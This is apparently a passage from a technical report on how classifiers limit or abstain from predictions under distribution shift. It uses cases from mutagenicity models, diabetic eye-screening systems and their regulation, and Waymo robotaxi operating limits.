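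Abstention can raise overall accuracy while making the answers for some groups worse. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstention widened accuracy gaps between groups on five image and text datasets. The problem was worst when the classifier relied on a shortcut that worked for most cases but caused errors on a smaller group.

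Suppose a classifier is right about 810 of 900 patients in a common group, but only 40 of 100 in a rare group. It then abstains whenever its confidence is low. In the common group it answers 738 cases and gets 720 right. In the rare group it answers 40 and gets 10 right, because the shortcut leads it to assign high confidence to wrong answers. Overall accuracy on the answered cases rises from 85% to 94%, but accuracy in the rare group falls from 40% to 25%.

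Jones and colleagues assume that confidence scores have a symmetric, bell-like distribution when scores for wrong answers are counted as negative. They prove that abstention then raises accuracy in groups where the classifier is right more than half the time, and lowers it where the classifier is right less than half the time.

The same reasoning applies if the groups are tumour and normal patches. The vision transformer in Zheng and colleagues' study classified only 20% of tumour patches correctly at the fifth hospital. If its confidence scores had the shape described earlier, abstaining on the least certain patches would worsen the bias towards misses, because the model would miss a larger share of the tumour patches it still classified.

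In Jones and colleagues' experiments, training the classifier to have similar accuracy in every group avoided the problem, and abstention then improved accuracy for all groups. This remedy may not work at a new hospital. In *WILDS*, a method that concentrates on the group with the most errors raised accuracy for the lowest-accuracy group of online comments from 56.0% to 70.0%. On Camelyon17, where the groups were the training hospitals, the method did not improve accuracy at the fifth hospital.

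Developers can also require a separate certificate for each group, so that good results in one cannot hide poor results in another. This requires many labels. Suppose the target is at most 10% wrong answers and the true rate is 5%. Priye and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of obtaining a certificate requires 179 labelled answers for a single group, but 450 for each group if there are fifty. If the true rate is 9%, close to the limit, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407.

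Groups with too few labels get no certificate, and the system abstains on all their cases. In one test with requests on 18 topics, the system abstained on every request for about six topics on average. On photographs of skin lesions, with a target of 90% correct answers, a single certificate covered 52% of cases, while separate certificates for the seven types of lesion covered 46%.

Merging small groups into larger ones makes certificates easier to obtain, but a merged certificate can hide a high error rate in one of the original groups. Priye and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep groups separate where fairness or the law requires it, or to decide before the analysis which groups they may merge. In the test with 18 topics, forbidding merges across topics reduced coverage by 17 to 25 percentage points.

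## Mutagenicity prediction limited to familiar chemicals

Developers can decide in advance which inputs a classifier will be used on, instead of having it abstain when its confidence is low. Toxicologists do this with models that predict whether a chemical damages DNA. They accept a prediction only if the chemical resembles those the model was built on. This range of chemicals is called the model's applicability domain, and drug regulators expect every such model to have one.

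### The Ames test and the models that predict it

The Ames test exposes bacteria, usually strains of *Salmonella*, to a chemical. The bacteria have a defect that stops them from growing without a particular nutrient. Some mutations reverse the defect, and the bacteria then form visible colonies. Laboratories generally call a chemical mutagenic if it produces at least twice as many colonies as appear without it. Different laboratories get the same result for about 85% of chemicals, according to *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship* (Honma, 2020).

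Many poisons are harmless below some dose, but toxicologists assume that no dose of a mutagen is entirely safe, because a single mutation could start a cancer. Medicines contain traces of chemicals left over from manufacturing, and many of these impurities are too scarce or unstable to isolate and test. Since 2014, an international guideline called ICH M7 has let drug makers predict an impurity's Ames test result from its structure instead of running the test.

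The guideline calls for two kinds of model. A rule-based model searches the molecule for structural alerts, which are fragments that experts have linked to DNA damage. A statistical model learns from thousands of past Ames results which fragments and properties are associated with mutagenicity. If neither model flags the impurity, the company can treat it as non-mutagenic without a laboratory test.

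If both models miss a mutagen, it can stay in the medicine at the levels allowed for ordinary impurities, and patients may take it for years. After a false positive, the company has to spend money and time testing the impurity or keeping it below a strict limit.

Unfamiliar chemicals are likely to cause the more dangerous error, a false negative. They are a case of covariate shift, since the structures are new but the chemistry of DNA damage is the same. A rule-based model typically returns a negative when it finds no structural alert, so it will miss a mutagen whose reactive part is not in its rules.

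### How developers draw the boundary

One method splits the molecule into fragments and looks for any that are absent from the training data. An unknown fragment is not necessarily dangerous. Amberg, Andaya and colleagues (2018), in *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results*, give the example of protecting groups, which chemists attach to a molecule to stop part of it from reacting. Such a group can put a molecule outside the model's domain while making it less reactive.

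Another method describes each chemical by a list of numbers, such as its weight and its count of each fragment, and measures the distance to the nearest training chemicals. *Deep Learning-driven research for drug discovery*, a study of malaria drugs, used this cut-off:

D = ȳ + Zσ

Here ȳ is the average distance between training chemicals and their nearest neighbours, σ is the standard deviation of those distances, and Z is a number the developers choose, in this case 0.5. The formula does not take prediction errors into account. If ȳ is 2.0 and σ is 0.6, the model accepts chemicals up to 2.3 away.

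Some programs use chemical similarity both to make predictions and to determine which chemicals are in their domain. One described in *A Comparison of Nine Machine Learning Mutagenicity Models* predicts from the Ames results of similar chemicals. If it finds none at the required similarity of 0.5, it lowers the requirement to 0.2 and gives a warning with any prediction it makes. If it still finds none, it makes no prediction.

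A third measure, leverage, comes from linear regression:

h = x′(X′X)⁻¹x

X is a table of the training data with one row per chemical and one column per measurement, x lists the new chemical's measurements in a single column, and ′ swaps rows and columns. The usual cut-off is 3(p + 1)/n, where p is the number of measurements and n is the number of training chemicals.

Suppose the model uses one measurement, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across 100 training chemicals. Leverage is then x²/100 and the cut-off is 0.06, so the model rejects chemicals more than about 2.4 standard deviations from the average. With several measurements, the formula also accounts for how they vary together. A molecule that is heavy for its number of atoms can have high leverage even if neither its weight nor its number of atoms is unusual.

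Leverage measures distance from the centre of the training data, even if no training chemicals are near it. If half the training chemicals are at −1 and half at +1, a new chemical at 0 has a leverage of zero, although a nearest-neighbour check might reject it. Whether a chemical counts as familiar therefore depends on the method.

### Mutagens inside and outside the domain

Amberg and colleagues collected predictions and Ames results for 15,886 chemicals from drug companies' private collections. Most were probably new to the models, which developers usually build from public data. Of these chemicals, 17.25% were mutagens. The table shows the percentage of mutagens for each pair of model results, with the number of chemicals in brackets. An indeterminate result means the chemical was inside the model's domain but the evidence conflicted.

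| Rule-based model | Statistical: negative | Statistical: indeterminate | Statistical: out of domain | Statistical: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 8.1% (7,978) | 23.2% (668) | 11.8% (2,027) | 24.7% (353) |
| Indeterminate | 11.8% (314) | 20.4% (93) | 28.2% (78) | 27.7% (155) |
| Out of domain | none | none | 11.8% (1,558) | none |
| Positive | 37.5% (499) | 50.6% (516) | 36.2% (296) | 59.7% (1,253) |

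Among chemicals that the rule-based model called negative, 23.2% were mutagens when the statistical model's result was indeterminate, compared with 11.8% when the chemical was outside the statistical model's domain. Even chemicals outside both models' domains were mutagens less often than the collection as a whole. Amberg and colleagues suggest that many out-of-domain chemicals resemble new drugs that lack reactive parts.

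Most of the dangerous errors occurred inside the domain. Both models classified about 650 mutagens there as non-mutagenic, nearly a quarter of all the mutagens in the collection. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the Ames test.

Some statistical models still calculate a probability for chemicals outside their domain. Among such chemicals that the rules had cleared, 8.8% were mutagens when the probability was below 0.2, and 17.1% when it was between 0.2 and 0.4. The probability was therefore still informative outside the model's domain.

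After an out-of-domain or indeterminate result, a company generally needs an expert review before it can call the impurity non-mutagenic. The reviewer may look for similar chemicals with known Ames results, check whether the unfamiliar part of the molecule could react with DNA, or run another model. If none of this supports a non-mutagenic conclusion, the company can run an Ames test or treat the impurity as a mutagen and limit its amount.

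In one case, the unfamiliar fragment was also part of the drug, which had tested negative. The impurity differed from the drug only by a non-reactive group, so the reviewers cleared it. In another case, a second statistical model flagged a possibly reactive group, and the most similar tested compounds with that group were mutagens. The reviewers classed the impurity as a suspected mutagen, although the rule-based model had found no alert.

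Of the impurities in drugs approved in 2016 and 2017, 18% had an out-of-domain result. When the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed 519 impurities, its experts changed 61% of the indeterminate results to negative and 11% to positive, and left the rest unresolved. Measuring how often the experts were right would require Ames tests of the same impurities.

### The international Ames challenges

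Models usually do well on chemicals from the collection their developers used. A recent model in *SAR Modeling to Predict Ames Mutagenicity Across Different Salmonella typhimurium Strains* had a sensitivity and specificity of about 91% on its own collection of 7,535 chemicals.

Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences set a harder test. From 2014 to 2017, it gave 12 developers the structures of 12,140 chemicals whose Ames results were confidential. The developers ran 17 models in three rounds, and after each round they received the answers and could improve their models. Honma reports these averages:

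| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 56.7% | 58.0% | 57.1% |
| Specificity | 77.7% | 84.2% | 79.9% |
| Accuracy | 74.7% | 80.3% | 76.7% |
| Coverage (range) | 91.4% (58–100%) | 89.1% (23–100%) | 92.3% (75–100%) |

The models missed more than 40% of mutagens and wrongly flagged about 20% of non-mutagens. Adding thousands of training examples barely changed the average sensitivity. Honma considers an accuracy of 80% close to the limit set by disagreement between laboratories. But only about 14.5% of the chemicals were mutagens, so a program that labelled every chemical non-mutagenic would have been right about 85.5% of the time.

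Two commercial models missed even more mutagens in an earlier test on 367 food flavourings. *Development of a new quantitative structure–activity relationship model for predicting Ames mutagenicity* reports that the models caught only 39% and 25% of the mutagens, although both were about 88% accurate overall.

A second challenge ran from 2020 to 2022 with 1,589 new chemicals and 21 teams, which could train their models on data from the first. *Progress in Predicting Ames Test Outcomes from Chemical Structures* (Uesawa, 2024) reports that the results were generally weaker. Teams in both challenges could choose which chemicals to predict, so they could improve their scores by skipping difficult ones. Uesawa reanalysed 109 models to estimate the effect and found that the best would have had a balanced accuracy of 76.9% if it had predicted every chemical.

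Models that made predictions for a smaller share of chemicals tended to score better, but this share, or coverage, explained only about 8% of the variation in balanced accuracy. For one leading model, Uesawa estimated that cutting coverage from 90% to 30% would raise the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, from 59.2% to 63.1%. The estimate comes from comparing different models, so it may not match what happens when a single model narrows its domain.

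Older models for other kinds of toxicity covered far fewer chemicals. *QSAR models for reproductive toxicity and endocrine disruption in regulatory use* (Jensen, Niemelä and colleagues, 2008) applied six models to 57,014 industrial chemicals. The models predicted harm to reproduction or interference with hormones, and each was trained on 191 to 595 chemicals. Each model's domain included between 43% and 61% of the industrial chemicals.

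Jensen and colleagues rejected any prediction that came with a software warning, which they note raised overall accuracy but lowered sensitivity. They planned to send the chemicals flagged as toxic to Denmark's environment agency for a list of suspected hazards. Such a list leaves out both the chemicals predicted to be non-toxic and those with no usable prediction, so readers could mistake one group for the other.

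### Aromatic amines

Predictions can be wrong even for chemicals with familiar structures. Aromatic amines are common ingredients in drug manufacture and well known to toxicologists. Enzymes can turn them into unstable ions that bind to DNA, and small changes elsewhere in the molecule affect how easily this happens. Aniline, the simplest aromatic amine, is not mutagenic in the Ames test. Adding a methyl group (one carbon and three hydrogen atoms) next to the amine group makes it mutagenic, but adding it at either of the other two possible positions does not. The three versions contain almost the same fragments, so many distance measures would place them close together.

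In *A local QSAR model based on the stability of nitrenium ions*, Furukawa, Ono and colleagues (2022) tested four commercial models on 85 aromatic amines from their company, Mitsubishi Tanabe Pharma. They also tested a calculation of the DNA-binding ion's stability.

| Model | Accuracy | Mutagens missed | Harmless flagged | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derek Nexus, rule-based | 57.6% | 64.7% | 8.8% | 100% |
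| CASE Ultra, rule-based | 44.7% | 60.8% | 47.1% | 100% |
| CASE Ultra, statistical | 57.6% | 37.5% | 50.0% | 77.6% |
| Leadscope, statistical | 50.0% | 56.8% | 38.5% | 82.3% |
| Ion stability | 69.4% | 25.5% | 38.2% | 100% |

Since 60% of the compounds were mutagens, labeling them all as mutagens would have been more accurate than using any of the commercial models. Yet the two rule-based models made predictions for every compound, and Leadscope placed only 7.1% outside its domain. The ion calculation did better, probably because it models the cause of the damage and does not depend on resemblance to known chemicals. The size of its advantage is uncertain because there were only 85 compounds.

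### Whether distance predicts error

Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017) compared distance measures with classifiers' own confidence in *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*. They used ten datasets, one of which contained Ames test results for 6,512 chemicals. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, they used each measure to rank the predictions for each class from most to least reliable, then calculated the AUROC. A random ranking would have given 0.80 and a perfect one 0.96. The classifier's own probability gave 0.87, while seven distance measures gave 0.78 to 0.81, about the same as a random ranking.

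Distance measures ignore the boundary between the classes. An isolated chemical can be easy to classify if it lies far from that boundary, while a chemical in a crowded region can be difficult if it lies close to it. However, the test chemicals came from the same collections as the training chemicals, so this was a weak test of how well distance measures work on unfamiliar kinds of chemicals.

A more recent study found larger errors outside the domain, but distance may not explain the whole difference. *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data* (Tiwari, Mądra-Gackowska and colleagues, 2026) predicted how readily chemicals pass from the blood into the brain. The typical error was 0.435 on a logarithmic scale for 199 compounds inside the domain and 0.960 for 13 outside it. Nine of the 13 were outside because their leverage exceeded the cut-off of 0.166. The other four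 had familiar structures, and the researchers put them outside because their prediction errors were more than three standard deviations.

This makes the comparison circular, because a group selected partly for large errors will have large errors. If the standard deviation was the 0.473 reported for the test compounds, each of the four predictions was off by at least 1.42. Together, they account for at least two-thirds of the group's squared error, so the nine distant compounds had a typical error of at most about 0.66. Distance may still have made predictions somewhat worse, but nine compounds are too few to tell. The error criterion also can't be used for a new chemical, because calculating the error requires measuring the correct answer.

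Daood, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Modeling for ABC Transporter Efflux and Inhibition*, defined the domain by confidence instead. Their models estimated the probability that a chemical interacts with proteins that pump drugs out of cells, and they counted probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 as out of domain. This rule ignores similarity to the training data, so it includes a chemical unlike any in the training data if the model gives it 0.95 and excludes a near copy of a training chemical if the model gives it 0.5. They found no significant improvement, and even a large one would have shown only that confidence predicts error.

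Distance from the training data can still be a useful check when a classifier's confidence is not. *PROFIS*, a program for designing molecules, searches for ones that a classifier labels with high confidence. Because the search selects for confidence, confidence cannot also be used to check the results, so the program's developers used distance instead.

The drug companies' data allow a better test because the statistical models' domains indicate which chemicals were unfamiliar, and the rule-based models still classified most of those chemicals. The error rates below come from the counts and percentages in the table of Amberg and colleagues' results. They exclude chemicals for which the rule-based result was indeterminate or out of domain.

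| Statistical model's domain | Mutagens the rules missed | Harmless chemicals the rules flagged | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 43% | 12% | 17% |
| Outside | 69% | 10% | 18% |

The total error rate was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar chemicals, but the rules missed a much larger share of the unfamiliar mutagens, a bias that comparing overall accuracy would have hidden. The companies used different models and had different proportions of mutagens, which may explain part of the gap. Still, models that classify a chemical as non-mutagenic when they find no known alert would be expected to miss more unfamiliar mutagens.

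## Diabetic eye screening limited by camera, patient and image

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In this condition, called diabetic retinopathy, vessels leak or become blocked, and fragile new ones grow in the most advanced stage, proliferative retinopathy. Diabetes can also cause macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that can blur vision. About 30% of people with diabetes have some retinopathy, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026). Early treatment can prevent blindness, but early damage often causes no symptoms, so health services photograph the retinas of people with diabetes every year or two.

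A screening classifier uses these photographs to decide whether a patient should see an eye specialist or wait for the next routine screening. It typically refers patients with moderate or worse retinopathy, or with macular edema. A missed case may go untreated until the next screening, while a false alarm sends the patient on an unnecessary trip and takes up a specialist's time.

Like mutagenicity models, eye-screening classifiers come with limits on their use. They are only for certain patients, named cameras and photographs clear enough to grade.

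### Google's system on Thai photographs

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok. Its national screening programme therefore relies on nurses, technicians and general ophthalmologists to grade photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested a Google network on photographs the programme had already taken of 7,517 patients. The network caught 96.8% of images with moderate or worse retinopathy, while the programme's graders caught 73.4%. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 95.6% compared with 98.0%.

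Both sensitivity estimates were probably too high. When the network and the grader agreed, the researchers usually treated their answer as correct, so an image that both had wrongly cleared counted as healthy. Specialists checked a sample of these images and found some errors. Extrapolating from that sample lowered the estimates to 86.2% for the network and 61.1% for the graders.

The researchers also left out 4,595 of the 29,943 images (15%) because the network, the grader or both had marked them as too poor to grade. They acknowledge that this may have made the network look more accurate than it would be in use.

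### Rejected images in eleven clinics

Google then put the system into Thai clinics, where nurses took the photographs and could get a result within minutes instead of waiting up to 10 weeks for a specialist. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven of these clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). They found that the clinics could not always produce images of the quality the system required.

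The developers trained the network on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a certain standard. It rejected more than a fifth of the clinics' images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Beede explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that lighting differed between clinics and that some photographs were blurred or had dark areas, which could hide signs of disease.

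Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing images. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in two hours.

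During the study, the team changed the rule for rejected images so that specialists reviewed them with the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral. This avoided some unnecessary trips but brought back part of the specialist workload that the system was supposed to reduce.

The fieldwork accompanied a larger study of the system's accuracy, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), in which Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues followed 7,651 patients at nine sites. The system caught 91.4% of cases of vision-threatening retinopathy with a specificity of 95.4%. Thai retina specialists who checked every image caught 84.8%, with almost the same specificity. The study excluded people who had already been diagnosed with severe disease, had undergone laser treatment or retinal surgery, or had another eye disease that required a specialist.

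The sites referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), including those with ungradable images or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of retinopathy. Retinal Physician reports that the system rejected between 8% and 39% of images in this study.

Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, accept the accuracy results but note that the study did not show whether instant results led more patients to attend referral appointments or whether the system saved money. They add that finding more disease helps patients only if they can get treatment.

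### How rejected images change the sensitivity

An image-quality gate rejects poor photographs to keep the classifier on images like those it was trained on. It is a form of abstention, but it depends on whether the retina is clearly visible rather than on the classifier's confidence in a diagnosis. Without a gate, poor photographs would probably cause more misses than false alarms, because blur and shadow can hide the small spots and leaks that indicate disease.

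Accuracy on accepted images leaves out the patients whose images the gate rejects. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 people, of whom 100 need a specialist. The gate rejects the images of 200 people, including 40 of those 100. Among the other 800, the classifier flags 57 of the 60 who need a specialist and 37 of the 740 who don't. The table assumes that everyone the classifier flags sees a specialist.

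| Rejected patients | People in need who see a specialist | Others who see a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 57 of 60 (95%) | 37 of 740 (5%) |
| All see a specialist | 97 of 100 (97%) | 197 of 900 (22%) |
| Half see a specialist | 77 of 100 (77%) | 117 of 900 (13%) |
| None see a specialist | 57 of 100 (57%) | 37 of 900 (4%) |

A study could report 95% sensitivity in all these situations, but patients' outcomes depend on what the clinic does after a rejection and whether patients can make the extra trip.

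A gate can also fail by accepting images it should reject. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent comparison, tested eight commercial systems on images from 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. In England, patients with ungradable images need further review, just like those with referable disease. The researchers therefore calculated sensitivity twice, once excluding patients with ungradable images and once counting them as cases to catch. A system caught such a patient if it flagged retinopathy or reported that it could not assess the images.

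| System | Sensitivity, ungradable left out | Sensitivity, ungradable counted | Same, age 75 and over | Flagged without referable disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 95.9% | 92.8% | 69.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | 96.8% | 39.8% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 92.3% | 88.3% | 60.1% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 83.5% | 74.3% | 25.5% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 44.0% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.3% | 70.0% | 19.1% |
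| MONA | 84.2% | 75.2% | 59.1% | 13.5% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 78.5% | 72.3% | 24.6% |

England requires its human graders to have a sensitivity above 85%. Two systems fell short when the researchers excluded ungradable images, and five did when they included them. MONA's sensitivity dropped the most because it cleared many patients whose photographs human graders had found ungradable.

The systems did much better on severe disease, catching between 95.8% and 99.5% of proliferative cases. Most of the variation came from patients with mild retinopathy and signs of macular disease. Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that such systems can safely sort patients for human grading. In that role, a false alarm takes up a grader's time but does not send the patient to hospital. But the systems would save very different amounts of work, because they flagged between 23% and 74% of all visits.

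### Which patients and cameras have more rejections

Older people's images are rejected more often. Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, analysed 19,408 images from the Thai programme, 21% of which were ungradable. Patients with ungradable images averaged 66 years old, compared with 58 for the others, and had worse eyesight. Many such patients have cataracts, which cloud the lens and blur the photograph, according to Limwattanayingyong, Nganthavee and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*.

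Age also affects accuracy on the images that remain. In London, all eight systems raised more false alarms among people aged 75 and over than among those aged 30 to 44. DRISTi's false-alarm rate was 66% in the older group and 25% in the younger. Seven of the eight systems also missed more referable disease in the older group, even when ungradable images were left out. Human graders also missed more of the most serious cases in older patients, so the photographs are probably part of the problem.

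Between 6% and 43% of images in the Thai data were ungradable, depending on the camera. On gradable images, the network's sensitivity ranged from 89.7% to 98.7%, though the lowest figure came from few cases, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 97%. The cameras were in different places, with different patients and staff, so these gaps do not measure the effect of the camera alone.

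The gate's own errors varied more. The gate is also a classifier, so the shift it is meant to guard against can affect it too. The network correctly identified 95.1% of ungradable images from the Kowa VX 20 camera, but only 39.6% of those from the Nidek AFC 210. Its AUROC for this task on the Nidek images was 0.98, so it ranked them by quality almost perfectly, but its threshold was wrong for that camera.

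### Conditions on the first US systems

In 2018 the FDA, the US medical device regulator, authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous screening system, meaning one that gives a result without a specialist reading the images. The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and it is limited to photographs from one camera model, the Topcon NW400.

Digital Diagnostics now sells the system as LumineticsCore. Its *Indications for Use* sets the minimum age at 22 and excludes people who are pregnant, have symptoms such as blurred vision or floaters, or have a diagnosis of macular edema or severe retinopathy. Several of these exclusions do little harm, because someone with blurred vision or known severe disease needs a specialist regardless of the screening result.

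The main trial tested the system under similar conditions. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the FDA's summary, staff who had never photographed eyes before were given four hours of training and then photographed 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. The analysis included 819 patients, and the system detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%.

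Another 33 patients got no usable result from the system, mostly or entirely because of image quality. If they had the disease at the same rate as the other patients, about 8 of them had it, and counting those 8 as missed lowers the sensitivity to 84%. If all 33 had it and were counted as missed, the sensitivity would be 75%. To address this risk, the FDA requires clinics to retest or refer anyone without a result, and it warns that these patients may have vision-threatening retinopathy or a cataract. The missing results don't lead to missed cases if every clinic follows this rule and every patient attends the follow-up.

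Better photographs can prevent most rejections. In the FDA (2023) summary for a competing system, EyeArt, the system gave a result for 88.4% of eyes without eye drops. After staff used drops to widen the pupils where needed, it gave a result for 99.1%, and sensitivity stayed at about 95%. So few rejections remained that counting every unreadable image as an error barely changed the sensitivity. But the drops take time to work and blur the patient's vision for some hours, so a busy clinic may avoid them.

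The same document shows why regulators specify the camera. The maker of EyeArt wanted to add the Topcon NW400 to the two Canon models already on EyeArt's label, so it photographed the same patients with both brands. EyeArt wrongly flagged 13.6% of healthy eyes in the Canon images and 8.9% in the Topcon images, while sensitivity was similar. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the comparison is fairer than the Thai one because the patients were the same. According to Innolitics, a third system, AEYE-DS, which the FDA cleared in 2022, is also limited to the Topcon NW400.

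Restricting a model to certain cameras can cause problems in practice. Bora, Tiwari and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Stratification for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Order Using Deep Learning*, tested a related Google model at five Thai hospitals but had to exclude one hospital from the analysis, partly because it had used an incompatible camera at the patients' second visit.

Limiting which patients are screened can also change a system's accuracy. When a programme refers the people whose disease it detects, those who return for the next screening have less disease, and the disease they do have is harder to see. Limwattanayingyong and colleagues simulated this with Thai patients photographed twice, two years apart. Vision-threatening disease fell from 12.3% of patients in the first round to 5.1% in the second. The network's sensitivity fell from 95% to 90%, and the share of its positive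 results that were correct fell from 87% to 69%.

If sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their first-round levels, 72% of alarms would have been correct at the lower prevalence, so rarity explains most of that last drop. Sensitivity probably fell because the disease was subtler. A system used only on people without a diagnosis will be given more of these difficult cases, and a successful screening programme will keep producing them.

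### How the law ties approval to a setting

The FDA clears a device for particular indications, which are the uses and patients listed on its label. The manufacturer may not promote it for other uses, but US law generally lets doctors use it on other patients.

Retraining a classifier or adding a camera can change its errors. The 2018 authorisation of IDx-DR included a protocol for deciding which changes needed a new application. Since December 2022, US law has also allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. FDA guidance allows plans to cover new sources of the same kind of input, which could include another camera model.

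The European Union's AI Act addresses the setting more directly. Its rules for high-risk systems cover most AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval, and three articles bear on distribution shift:

- Article 10 requires training and test data to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system is meant to work.
- Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, the input data it needs.
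- Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to follow those instructions and monitor the system. Where they control the input data, they must also make sure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

Article 10 would count against a developer who tested an eye-screening system only on clear scans and then sold it to dim, crowded clinics. Article 26 would make a clinic partly responsible for its lighting and choice of camera. None of the three articles expressly requires a developer to publish the share of patients whose images its system rejects.

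As of December 2026, these duties do not yet bind eye-screening systems. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but under its original timetable the high-risk rules apply to medical devices only from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date by up to a year. Meanwhile, the EU's medical device rules already require manufacturers to state a device's intended purpose and patients. Google's system had European approval that also covered Thailand when the clinics had trouble with rejected images. MIT Technology Review noted at the time that US and European approval rules focused mainly on accuracy.

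US indications and change control plans are in force, but the evidence behind a label can be limited. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices cleared from 2015 to 2020. Only 37 reported a test at more than one site. Some of the others may also have been tested at several sites, but a hospital could not tell from the summary. The eye-screening systems were tested at more sites than most, with 10 for IDx-DR and six for the 2023 test of EyeArt. As with sepsis alarms, a clinic with different patients would still need to check the results locally.

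Much less is known about how often clinics use these systems outside their labels. An insurance claim may record an automated eye test but not which camera was used or whether the patient had symptoms. One documented example is a randomised trial, described in Retinal Physician, in which all the young people offered an AI eye test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. The trial used LumineticsCore, and its participants were 8 to 21 years old, below the minimum age on the system's label. The trial shows how much screening could be missed under a strict age limit, but completing a test does not mean that its result was right.

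## Robotaxis limited to set roads and weather

The conditions on an eye-screening system's label protect patients only if clinics follow them, whereas a robotaxi company can program its cars to reject any trip that breaks its conditions. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading robotaxi service in the United States. Its cars carry passengers without a driver, but only in certain cities and on certain roads, and the company pauses service in some weather.

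Together these conditions form the car's operational design domain. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, defines this domain as the operating conditions for which a driving system is specifically designed, including limits on place, weather, time of day, and the kinds of road and traffic present.

Waymo describes its system as Level 4 on the driving automation scale. A Level 4 car does all the driving within the conditions it is designed for, and must stop safely by itself if something fails, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents.

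### How a company writes down and enforces the limits

A written domain is a list of permitted and excluded conditions. The standard ISO 34503 sorts them into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light), and moving elements (such as other traffic). Some of these conditions rarely change, so a car can check them before a trip begins. For example, if freeways are excluded, it can use its map to reject a route that includes one.

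Weather can change during a trip, so it has to be monitored continuously. Waymo monitors forecasts, official alerts and live conditions, and pauses service during intense rain or when flash flooding is possible, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). This check is also a classifier. A low threshold for pausing service cancels many trips that would have been safe, while a high one leaves some cars on the road when streets flood. The check can detect only hazards that someone has anticipated, whereas a shift detector is meant to flag anything unfamiliar.

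A robotaxi that meets a problem on the road can take another route, pull over or ask a remote human assistant. Stopping is riskier than most kinds of abstention because the car is still on the road, whereas a tumour classifier that declines to answer leaves the slide safely with a pathologist. When the power failed in San Francisco in 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

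### Recognising a hazard and deciding what to do

Classification is only part of driving. The software has to recognise a school bus, a traffic cone or a pool of water, and predict what other road users will do. Decision rules then determine whether the car slows, stops or continues. Waymo's recent failures involved both classification and decision rules.

Three of Waymo's reports to NHTSA describe them: *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on school buses, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on floods, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on freeway construction. A recall of this kind is a formal admission of a safety defect, but the cars usually stay in service while the company changes their software or their limits. The last row of the table comes from the NTSB report.

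| Incident | What the system recognised | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The stopped bus, but also, wrongly, that the car was in another vehicle's way | Stopped or slowed, then drove past |
| Phoenix freeways, April 2026 | Not the signs closing the ramp | Drove into construction zones |
| San Antonio flood, April 2026 | Water that might be too deep to cross | Slowed, then drove on |
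| San Francisco Bay Area freeways, May 2026 | Not the construction zone, or gave other hazards priority over it | Drove between cones into closed lanes |
| Austin school bus, January 2026 | A possible school bus, but a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" | Stopped, then drove past |

The car in San Antonio had already detected the water, so a better water detector would not have helped. The Phoenix failure, by contrast, was in recognition.

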